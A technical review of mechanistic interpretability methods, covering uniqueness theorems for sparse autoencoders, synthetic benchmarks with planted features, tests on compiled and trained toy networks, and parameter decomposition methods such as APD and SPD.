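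These results all assume an exact decomposition, so none of them covers NPEFF as Matena and Raffel run it. Their decomposition leaves a third or more of the squared norm unexplained, so very different sets of components could in principle fit about equally well.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

For sparse dictionaries, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) assumes that every record is an exact sum of at most $k$ of $m$ directions. It also requires the *spark condition*, that two different sums of $k$ directions never produce the same record. Any $2k$ directions must then be linearly independent, so a 960-dimensional activation could have at most 480 features active at once. The 32 latents of Matena and Raffel's SAEs are well within that limit.

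The remaining condition is on the data. If $k+1$ random examples are available for every possible set of $k$ directions, the dictionary is unique with probability one. That takes

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

examples, or about $10^{72}$ for 2,048 directions with 32 active at once. The Yahoo data has 100,000. The number is sufficient rather than necessary, and far fewer examples may do. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness under different conditions, which require at least as many examples as features. That is a modest demand, but the conditions also restrict how the features occur together, and nobody can check this without knowing the features.

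Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also consider dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that each activation is exactly a non-negative sum of at most $K$ "atomic" directions, and that different sparse sums produce clearly different activations. They also assume that every combination of $K$ features occurs on some possible input, with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size can fit the activations exactly with at most $K$ features per input. A smaller dictionary could fit them exactly only by using at least $2K$ features on some inputs. The combinations need only occur somewhere among all possible texts, which is less demanding than requiring them in a particular dataset.

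Real SAEs have too few latents for every feature and don't fit exactly, so the researchers prove another theorem for that case. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and $T(m)$ the sum of these fractions over all features after the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents and nearly optimal loss recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge c\,T(m),$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The SAE must use the right number of active latents, each feature must sometimes occur without each other feature, and the strengths must vary smoothly.

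The guarantee can be very weak. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha > 1$, the number of features it covers grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the number of latents. Michaud and colleagues' theory gives an exponent of about 1.08 for quanta. If features had the same exponent, an SAE with 256 times as many latents would be guaranteed to recover only about 1.5 times as many features. In simulations, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that SAEs recover a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

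They also tested whether real SAEs behave as the theory predicts, on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents matched a direction in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis. This is good evidence that SAEs pick up some structure that doesn't depend on their size or exact training data. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so many of the matches may be rough. The test also doesn't show that the models use these directions.

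One failure of uniqueness remains even in this theory. Suppose a feature for potatoes is active only when a feature for food is. Let their strengths be $z_p$ and $z_f$ and their directions $a_p$ and $a_f$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_f\,a_f + z_p\,a_p = (z_f + \lambda z_p)\,a_f + z_p\,(a_p - \lambda a_f).$$

The right-hand side uses the same number of latents, active on the same texts, but the potato latent has a different direction. The data can determine when this latent is active without determining its direction. Steering a model by adding the latent's direction to an activation would be a different intervention for each value of $\lambda$.

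*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents. Two training runs could therefore learn all the same directions but activate different latents on the same example.

They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the strengths are nearly determined. The reconstruction error must be small on almost every input, no two latents may always occur together, and the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, must be close to perpendicular. The last condition is easier to check than the usual version, which covers every possible combination of directions.

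Real SAEs meet these conditions only loosely. On activations from Pythia-160M, scaled to unit length, a TopK SAE had a squared error of 0.166. The eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between its directions would all be 1 if the directions were perpendicular, but they typically differed from 1 by about 0.43. A modified SAE with a more powerful encoder improved on both measures, but its directions agreed slightly less between runs, with a mean cosine of 0.80 instead of 0.81. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure fails to find the best solution.

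### Where training can get stuck

Training may not find the true features even when they are an optimal solution. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they are optimal when the SAE has enough latents, features are so rare that an input almost never contains two, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The dot product condition conflicts with strong superposition, since a space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $2n$ such directions. For SmolLM2's activations the limit is 1,920, fewer than the 2,048 latents of the Yahoo SAE.

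Tang and colleagues study the other places where training might stop. In their simplest example, two features lie along the axes of a plane, and only one is present at a time. The SAE has two latents, one that responds equally to both features and has the decoder direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and one that is *dead* (never activates). The SAE reconstructs both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a squared error of ½ each and a total loss of 1. Using one latent for each feature would reduce the loss to 0. But no small change to the encoder alone reduces the loss, and neither does any change to the decoder alone. Such a point is a *partial minimum*.

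Tang and colleagues prove that partial minima with positive loss are common. They consider any division of the features into groups, one group per latent, in which at least one latent responds to several features. If some encoder can produce that pattern, one of these minima has it too.

The theorem doesn't show how often training ends at such a point, because training changes the encoder and decoder together. In the two-feature example, the loss stays at 1 along a path of joint changes to both. At the end of the path, the active latent represents one feature perfectly and the other feature is missing. Random variation in training could move the SAE along this path, but the dead latent would still receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it couldn't learn the missing feature. This fits an experiment by Tang and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, in which resetting an SAE's dead latents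 during training lowered the final loss.

The same framework explains *feature absorption*, where a latent for a general concept fails to activate on a special case. A latent for dogs might respond to huskies and golden retrievers but not to border collies, which have their own latent. The theorem shows that if an encoder can group inputs correctly by general concept, some encoder can also produce that grouping with one special case split off. Absorption is therefore possible, but the theorem doesn't show that training favours it.

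All of this relies on an approximation that treats features as occurring one at a time. If each of $n$ features is present on at most a fraction $q$ of inputs, its error is at most $n^2 q^2$ times the largest possible loss. The theorem allows $q$ to be as high as $1/n$, but at that value the bound equals the largest possible loss and is uninformative. The bound is useful only when the average number of features per input is well below one. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents makes sense only if activations contain many features at once, and even Tang and colleagues' synthetic data has about ten per input.

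## Tests on synthetic activations with planted features

Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they have chosen. They pick unit vectors $w_i$, one per feature. To make an activation, they select a few features at random, scale each one's vector by a strength and add up the scaled vectors. They then train an SAE on a million or more of these activations and compare its decoder directions $d_j$ with the planted ones.

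### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the *best cosine match* of a planted feature,

$$r_i = \max_j \frac{w_i\cdot d_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

A researcher might count a feature as recovered if $r_i$ is above 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. This score allows several features to share one latent. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) prevents this by pairing features with latents one to one to maximize total similarity. It is the average absolute cosine across these pairs. Even random directions score above zero. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest feature.

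*F1* measures how well a latent's activations match the occurrences of its feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

Finally, *explained variance* measures reconstruction:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|v-\hat v\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|v-\mathbb{E}v\|^2}.$$

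It is the only one of these scores that doesn't require knowing the features, so researchers can also use it on real networks.

Explained variance can be perfect even when an SAE's latents don't match the planted features. Suppose two planted features lie along the axes of a plane, and exactly one is present at a time, with strength 1. An SAE with latent directions $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ can rebuild $(1, 0)$ exactly as 2.86 times the first direction plus 2.14 times the second, and $(0, 1)$ with the two numbers swapped. Its explained variance is then 1, but each direction is 37 degrees from the nearest planted feature, and both latents are active on every input. If the features are equally common, each latent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

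Allowing only one active latent would rule out this solution, but such limits help less when there are many directions to choose from. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best direction for any given activation has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so it explains 12 per cent of the squared length. If each further direction explained 12 per cent of what was left, 20 directions would explain 92 per cent. The later ones would explain somewhat less, and an SAE's encoder can't search so carefully, but a dictionary unrelated to the features could still reconstruct the data quite well.

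### Three designs that missed almost everything

Korznikov and colleagues used these dimensions. They drew 3,200 feature directions uniformly from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, and feature strengths from a log-normal distribution centred near 1. On average, 20 features were active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data.

In the first version of the data, every feature was present with probability 0.00625. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a best cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per example leaves less room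 for alternative solutions.

In the second version, the features' probabilities ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most frequent ones. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance, so explained variance could not be used to distinguish the best SAE from the worst.

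The frequencies help to explain why rare features are easy to miss. The most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent, so an SAE that ignores the rarer half reconstructs the activations almost as well.

The space is also unusually crowded. Even if an SAE used the true directions in its encoder, the other active features would add random interference to each dot product, typically nearly half as large as a feature's own strength. Among 3,200 latents, many absent features would then score higher than features that are present. If the SAE kept the top 20, roughly 13 would be wrong. An SAE can therefore find the true directions and still fail to detect which features are active.

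The ranking is different on other data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at once. With 3,072 equally common features, TopK and ordinary ReLU SAEs both reached an average cosine of 0.98 between planted and learned features matched one-to-one. With about 9,000 features, TopK fell to 0.23 while ReLU still reached 0.78. With about 12,000, TopK scored 0.18, little better than random directions would. Recovery also fell when some features were much more common than others. Choi and colleagues think this sensitivity may explain why earlier synthetic studies disagreed about whether SAEs work.

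Their own method drops the encoder and searches for the best sparse combination for each activation, with near-perfect recovery in all 16 settings tested. In a separate test, they kept the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and searched only for better strengths. With 3,072 features, this raised explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89. So the way the encoder estimates strengths can account for much of the reconstruction error, even when the directions are nearly right.

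### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual scores on real activations show that an SAE has learned anything. Real activations have no planted features to check against, so they compared trained SAEs with three versions that stayed partly random. In the first, they froze the decoder at random directions. In the second, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In the third, they froze the encoder at random weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

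The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment (guessing scores 0.5). The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
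| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe what activates each latent, then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90 per cent accurate for the trained SAE and 88 per cent accurate for the one kept near its random initialisation.

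The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs, but the least random baseline comes closest. Its constraint leaves room for a lot of learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder did much worse at editing. Across 30 comparisons on two models, trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. A probing accuracy of 0.7 is still poor evidence of a learned feature, since random directions score nearly as high.

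On real activations, TopK SAEs beat their frozen versions by no more than the other designs beat theirs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on planted features only because the data was simple. That doesn't follow if the scores are as insensitive as they argue, because a TopK SAE that had recovered the real features might score no higher.

### A larger benchmark with related features

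Real features are unlikely to occur independently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with more realistic relations between them. Their frequencies follow a power law, from 40 per cent of examples down to 1 in 2,000. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent, "dog", is also present. Features with the same parent never occur together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Features also have weak random correlations with one another. About 34 features are active at once.

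The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably have fewer latents than the model has features. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and an F1 of up to 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were somewhat behind, with similar results. SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on MCC, F1 and reconstruction.

Matching pursuit SAEs pick one latent at a time, subtract its contribution, and look for the latent that best fits the remainder. They had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well. The calculation with 3,200 random directions suggests that this happens because a careful search can find a good fit among the wrong directions when many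 directions share few dimensions.

In all the designs, allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision. By contrast, linear classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.97, so the information is easy to read from the activations. The labels give the classifiers a large advantage, but the comparison rules out missing information as the reason for the SAEs' errors.

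The ranking of designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark and found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they gave their Matryoshka SAEs an improved procedure for reviving dead latents. Differences in performance may therefore largely reflect how the SAEs were trained rather than how they were designed.

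### Learning by natural gradient

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published results on this benchmark. Its method, BeFOND, treats each latent as either on or off and estimates the probability that it is on. It updates these probabilities repeatedly instead of using an encoder, and each latent that becomes likely reduces the evidence for others with overlapping directions. In the paper's example, wet grass suggests either rain or a sprinkler, but a wet roof makes rain likely and so makes the sprinkler less likely. This competition matters most when many features share few dimensions. With 256 dimensions, it raised MCC from 0.28 to 0.69.

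BeFOND also trains its dictionary with *natural gradient* descent. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature affects its direction's average update only on examples where it is present, so a feature present on 1 example in 2,000 is learned 800 times more slowly than one present on 40 per cent. Natural gradient descent rescales the updates by the inverse of a Fisher matrix, which removes this difference under idealised conditions. This Fisher matrix comes from BeFOND's own model of the activations and, unlike the per-example matrices in NPEFF, contains no information about the network's output.

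Vafaii and colleagues gave every SAE 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature:

| | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
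| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The retuned versions use different sparsity targets and do more to prevent or revive dead latents. Retuning closed about nine-tenths of the gap in MCC between JumpReLU and BeFOND, and reduced the share of dead latents in the JumpReLU SAE from about half to 2 per cent. BeFOND's remaining lead is mainly in detecting when features are active. Matching pursuit did far better here than in the narrower test, so its tendency to fit the wrong directions may depend on having too few latents.

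Some of BeFOND's lead may come from the synthetic data. Vafaii and colleagues switched off the rule that scales a child's strength with its parent's, so each feature's strength typically varies by little more than a tenth, which suits latents that can only be on or off. In their measurements, BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. On Gemma-2-2B, its lead over the best SAE they trained on the same data was smaller, with scores of 0.789 against 0.774 for probing with one latent and 0.827 against 0.748 for editing.

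### The assumptions in the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Every planted activation is a sparse sum of directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real network. This argument holds only if real activations are at least as difficult in every other respect. They may be easier in some, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the overlap to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but that number is a guess. Choi and colleagues found that such settings can determine whether an SAE succeeds, so failure on one synthetic dataset is only moderate evidence about real networks.

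Success is even weaker evidence, because the data have the structure that the method is designed to find. For example, testing an SAE on planted separate directions does not show how it would perform on a network that represented the days of the week as a circle.

These tests also involve no network that reads the artificial activations or produces an output from them. A planted feature therefore cannot be a factor, and even a perfect score would not show that SAEs find factors. The tests are much better at exposing bad measures. They show that explained variance is a poor indicator of how well an SAE recovers the planted features, and that SAEs can miss rare features almost entirely with no visible effect on the reconstruction.

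### No equivalent for gradients or Fisher matrices

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for gradient clustering, G-NPEFF or NPEFF. Matena and Raffel compare the methods on language tasks, where the true factors are unknown. The closest test is in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), which writes gradients as sparse sums of directions in parameter space and tries this on small trained networks with known parts. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which has five features in two dimensions, they set the method to find five directions and it found one for each feature, though the reconstruction error was 19 per cent. The gradients came from a real network, so the researchers knew what the network computed but did not construct the gradients themselves.

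A researcher could easily test NPEFF on planted data by choosing some vectors $h_j$, adding up the matrices $h_jh_j^\top$ with random non-negative coefficients, and checking whether the factorisation returns the same vectors. But this test would assume NPEFF's model, just as the SAE tests assume sparse sums. A more informative test would be to plant the gradient of each answer's logit, choose the answers' probabilities, and compute the Fisher matrices from those. The contrasts between answers would then appear in the records as they do in a real network, and the researcher could measure how often NPEFF returns a contrast instead of a factor.

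## Tests on networks whose workings are known

To test whether a method finds factors, researchers need a network whose parts they already know. They can write a program and convert it into weights, or train a network on a task that requires known skills. With a trained network, they know what it has to do but can only infer how it does it.

### A program compiled into a transformer

Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights that carry them out. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of transformer layers. In *NPEFF*, Matena and Raffel (2023) tested the first version of their method on a network compiled with Tracr.

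The network's task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another ("entails") or not ("neutral"). Both sentences have the form "All (or Some) [subject] [verb] [object]". The verb never changes, so the input omits it and has seven tokens: a start token and the quantifier, subject and object of each sentence. The subjects and objects come from a hierarchy of 23 items, some of which are subtypes of others.

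The program compares the two subjects, and then the two objects, to see whether one is a subtype of the other (every item counts as a subtype of itself). It then combines the results with the quantifiers. If both sentences start with "All", the first entails the second when the second subject is a subtype of the first and the first object is a subtype of the second. For example, "All bovines eat grass" entails "All cows eat plants". If both start with "Some", the first subject must be a subtype of the second, and the condition on the objects is the same. If the first sentence starts with "Some" and the second with "All", the pair is always neutral.

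The exact rule is somewhat uncertain even for this network. Matena and Raffel say that "All cows eat grass" entails "Some bovines eat plants", but their published pseudocode would label this pair neutral, because when the first sentence begins with "All" and the second with "Some", it requires the second subject to be a subtype of the first.

The compiled network has 23 layers and 23.5 million parameters. Matena and Raffel computed Fisher matrices for 1,616 examples and factorised them twice, into 32 and into 128 components. For each component, they took the 128 examples with the highest coefficients and ran an automatic search for a property that all 128 shared, using a list based on the program's intermediate variables. They found at least one such property for 30 of the 32 components and for 92 of the 128. Some components count more than once in this breakdown:

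| What all 128 top examples share | 32 components | 128 components |
|---|---|---|
| A particular object in the first sentence | 20 | 30 |
| A particular object in the second sentence | 5 | 34 |
| An object above or below a particular item in the hierarchy | 2 | 6 |
| A relation between the two objects | 1 | 12 |
| A quantifier or pair of quantifiers | 4 | 40 |
| A relation between the two subjects | 0 | 1 |

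Matena and Raffel don't give a chance level, but the components' rankings are certainly not random. If half the examples began with "All" and a component ranked them at random, the probability that its top 128 all began with "All" would be $2^{-128}$. Even a property shared by 90% of the examples would appear in all of the top 128 only about once in 700,000 random rankings.

That is a weak test, however, because each example has only six tokens that vary, and a method that used only the inputs could easily form groups with a token in common. Matena and Raffel compared NPEFF with k-means on activations, but only for a language model and an image model. Running k-means on the raw inputs here, or NPEFF on a network of the same shape with random weights, would show how much of the result depends on the program.

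The breakdown also has gaps. The program's answer depends on the quantifiers, the relation between the objects and the relation between the subjects. The 32 components include one for each of the four pairs of quantifiers and one for the relation between the objects. None represents the relation between the subjects, although every "entails" answer requires it. With 128 components, one represents this relation, but only the case where the subjects are identical.

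Most of the 32 components are for particular objects. They match a real step in the program, identifying an object, but some must be repeats. With only 1,616 examples, at most 12 different objects can each appear in the first sentence of 128 examples, so at least eight of the 20 components for first-sentence objects share their object with another component.

Having only two answers may explain some of this, because each record then has a single direction, which makes it harder for the quantifiers, subjects and objects of one example to appear as separate components. The 2023 version also shortened the records by keeping only their largest entries, while the current version projects them at random and might therefore give different results. Matena and Raffel add that trained networks may work differently from compiled ones.

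### Skills known from the task

Researchers have mostly tested clustering on trained networks, using tasks where they know which skill each example requires. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a reasoning task called LEGO. Each puzzle defines five letters in a chain, such as $r = 1$, $y = \text{not } r$ and $b = \text{not } y$, with the definitions in scrambled order. The network has to find the value of one letter. Chen and colleagues count finding the first letter in the chain as one skill, the second as another, and so on.

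The experiment used k-means to sort puzzles into clusters, with 100 puzzles for each of the five skills. Clustering a pretrained language model's embeddings (its activations at the last token) put 24.8 per cent of the puzzles in the right group. This is no better than chance, because five random groups would score about 24 per cent when each is matched to the skill that suits it best. After the model was trained on the task, clustering its embeddings put 38.4 per cent in the right group.

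The best method, at 61.0 per cent, used training losses rather than activations or gradients. Chen and colleagues trained the model ten times on different mixtures of the skills and recorded the loss on each puzzle at 120 points in each run. They then clustered the puzzles by their 1,200 losses, expecting puzzles that require the same skill to become easier at the same time.

The 38.4 per cent is weaker evidence against embeddings than it looks. It comes from a model trained on randomly sampled puzzles for 6,000 steps. In the paper's main experiment, models trained by random sampling always found the first letter but were right only 48 to 58 per cent of the time on the others, where guessing gives 50. A network can't have a factor for a skill it lacks, and if this model was similar, it had hardly learned four of the five skills.

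The model may also divide the task differently from the researchers. Training on the second and fourth skills together helped it learn the fourth, but training on the third and fourth together did not, even though the third letter comes just before the fourth in the chain.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also group examples by how their losses change during training, but they first split each loss into parts. They trained a transformer with nine million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, predicting each digit of the answer as a token. The known skills include handling a digit in a given position and carrying a 1 from the column to its right. Predicting the tens digit after a carry requires both skills, so that prediction is probably polygenic.

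Clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions quite well, because the network learned different positions at different times, but the clusters did not recover carrying. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, 51 per cent of the tokens involved one, which is close to the rate of about 47 per cent for tens and hundreds digits with random numbers.

The researchers' own method, POLCA, follows the loss along separate directions in parameter space. At regular intervals in training, it picks the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions it already has. For one example and one direction $b$, let $g$ be the gradient of the example's loss at a checkpoint, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters up to the next checkpoint. Movement along $b$ then changes the loss by approximately

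$$(b\cdot g)\,(b\cdot\Delta).$$

The first factor is how sensitive the example is to movement along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the parameters along $b$. POLCA adds a second-order correction, sums the changes over training, and clusters the resulting curves separately for each direction. An example can therefore be in a digit cluster for one direction and a carry cluster for another, which a single clustering doesn't allow.

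| What the clustering used | Share of carries in the best cluster | Share of all carries it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Squared gradient along each direction | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| POLCA, first factor and second factor only | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| POLCA | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Random directions work nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, so most of the improvement comes from splitting the loss rather than from the choice of directions. The squared gradient, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call Fisher information, uses the same directions as POLCA but does much worse. Squaring removes the sign, so it doesn't distinguish examples whose loss falls after a parameter change from those whose loss rises. NPEFF's records also lack this sign, but they describe many directions at once in a fully trained network, so this result is only weak evidence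 about NPEFF.

Several choices favour POLCA. Its score is the best from dozens of directions, whereas the ordinary loss gives only one set of clusters. The researchers tuned the clustering on this task, where they could check the answer. For each direction, they also dropped the tokens whose loss rose along it, which averaged nearly half of all tokens. Still, the squared gradient's score was also the best from as many directions, and a gap of 0.31 is large. POLCA's main practical limit is that it needs frequent checkpoints from training, while gradient clustering, SAEs and NPEFF need only the final network.

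*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) applies gradient clustering, with random projections, to training data that mixes several "modes". A mode can be the search algorithm behind a solution to a number puzzle, or the teacher model that wrote an answer. When the modes are known, they can be used to check the clusters. But a mode is a property of the training text, and two teachers may differ only in wording, so clusters that match the teachers may not match any mechanisms in the network trained on their answers.

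Board games provide a similar check for SAEs. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on networks that predict the next move in transcripts of chess and Othello games. The rules determine the position after every move, so the researchers could check whether latents stood for facts such as a knight being on f3. The latents captured less of the position than linear probes trained with labels. The researchers knew what information the activations should contain, but not how the network used it to choose a move.

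### Decomposing the parameters

Like NPEFF, several recent methods aim to find parts of a network's processing, and their developers have tested them on small networks with a known structure. The closest to gradient clustering is local loss landscape decomposition, the sparse decomposition of gradients that Chrisman and colleagues tried on Elhage and colleagues' five-feature network.

Each gradient measures how a parameter change would move the network's output on one example towards or away from its output on another example, picked at random. With squared error as the distance, the gradient is

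$$\nabla_\theta\|f(x)-y_r\|^2 = 2J^\top\big(f(x)-y_r\big),$$

where $y_r$ is the other output and $J$ contains the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the parameters. Every random choice of $y_r$ mixes these derivatives differently. The records together can therefore cover the whole output, whereas gradient clustering uses the gradient for one answer.

Chrisman and colleagues also built harder networks. One uses a narrow hidden layer to multiply ten inputs by a matrix of random numbers, so computations for different inputs share weights. The method found ten directions, each corresponding to one input. The matrix entries the researchers read from these directions matched the true ones with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

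Another network squares each of five inputs. The method again found one direction per input, but it left a reconstruction error of 32 per cent, partly because its sparsity setting allowed only half a direction per example on average. When limited to three directions, the method found one for each of three inputs and missed the other two. This is better than mixing all five inputs together, because the directions it returns can still be trusted.

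In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduce attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes a network's parameter vector as a sum of component vectors. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, adds up only the top few, and trains those components so that the reduced network gives the same output as the original. It also favours components that involve few layers and low-rank matrices.

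One test network has 50 neurons and must compute 100 functions, each of the form $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. Because it has fewer neurons than functions, it uses several neurons to compute each function. APD found a component for each function, even when the researchers split the neurons between two layers. It also recovered the features in the five-feature network, although its components were about 10 per cent too small. The method's main drawbacks are that each component needs as much memory as the whole network, and that the results depend heavily on how many components are allowed per input.

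Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. A small auxiliary network predicts the importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies every piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can lose any fraction of its strength. Another penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so a piece should end up with a high importance only if the network needs it.

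This procedure also handles redundant processing, which Fisher matrices can miss. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the right output, SPD sometimes removes most of both at once. This changes the output, so at least one of them must get a high importance.

On the five-feature network and a larger one with 40 features, SPD's pieces had an average cosine of 1.000 with the true directions, and their average lengths were within about 1 per cent of the true lengths. SPD also succeeded where APD failed, on a variant with an extra matrix in the middle that leaves its input unchanged.

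APD and SPD give different results for the network with 100 functions. Both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the outgoing weights into 100 parts, whereas SPD returned 50 pieces that act together as a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey were originally unsure which result was right. They now believe SPD's is, because it matches the network's weights more closely and fits the theory better. They may well be right, but then part of the "known" structure comes from the method being tested. SPD also splits the outgoing weights into about 100 pieces if the penalty on importance is too high.

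Random removal can also miss combinations that matter. Two pieces may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing only one damages the output but removing both does not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces a version called VPD, which also searches for the most damaging combination of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

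Random removals raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27 per cent of its training. Removals chosen to do damage had a larger effect. A 20-step search found some that changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 160-step search raised this to 25. Some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore matter in combination, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable. Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so the decomposition can't be checked against them.

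### Grouping the pieces

SPD and VPD split a mechanism that spans several layers, or has a rank above one, into several pieces that someone then has to group. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a study for the company Goodfire, Mayner compared ten similarity measures for grouping them. The two main candidates were *coactivation*, which is high when two pieces are important on the same inputs, and *Fisher cosine*, which is high when they change the network's output in similar ways. Before running the comparison, Mayner registered the prediction that Fisher cosine would do better.

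The test used 20 decompositions, 15 from SPD and five from VPD, of small networks like the one with 100 functions. The true groups came from the networks' weights, and every measure had to produce the correct number of groups. Mayner scored the resulting groupings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 if two groupings match perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. The pair score in the table is the probability that two pieces from the same mechanism are more similar than two from different mechanisms, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

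| Similarity | ARI, 20 trained networks | Pair score, same networks | ARI, 27 planted decompositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.997 | −0.002 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Control without directions | −0.02 | 0.45 | −0.09 |

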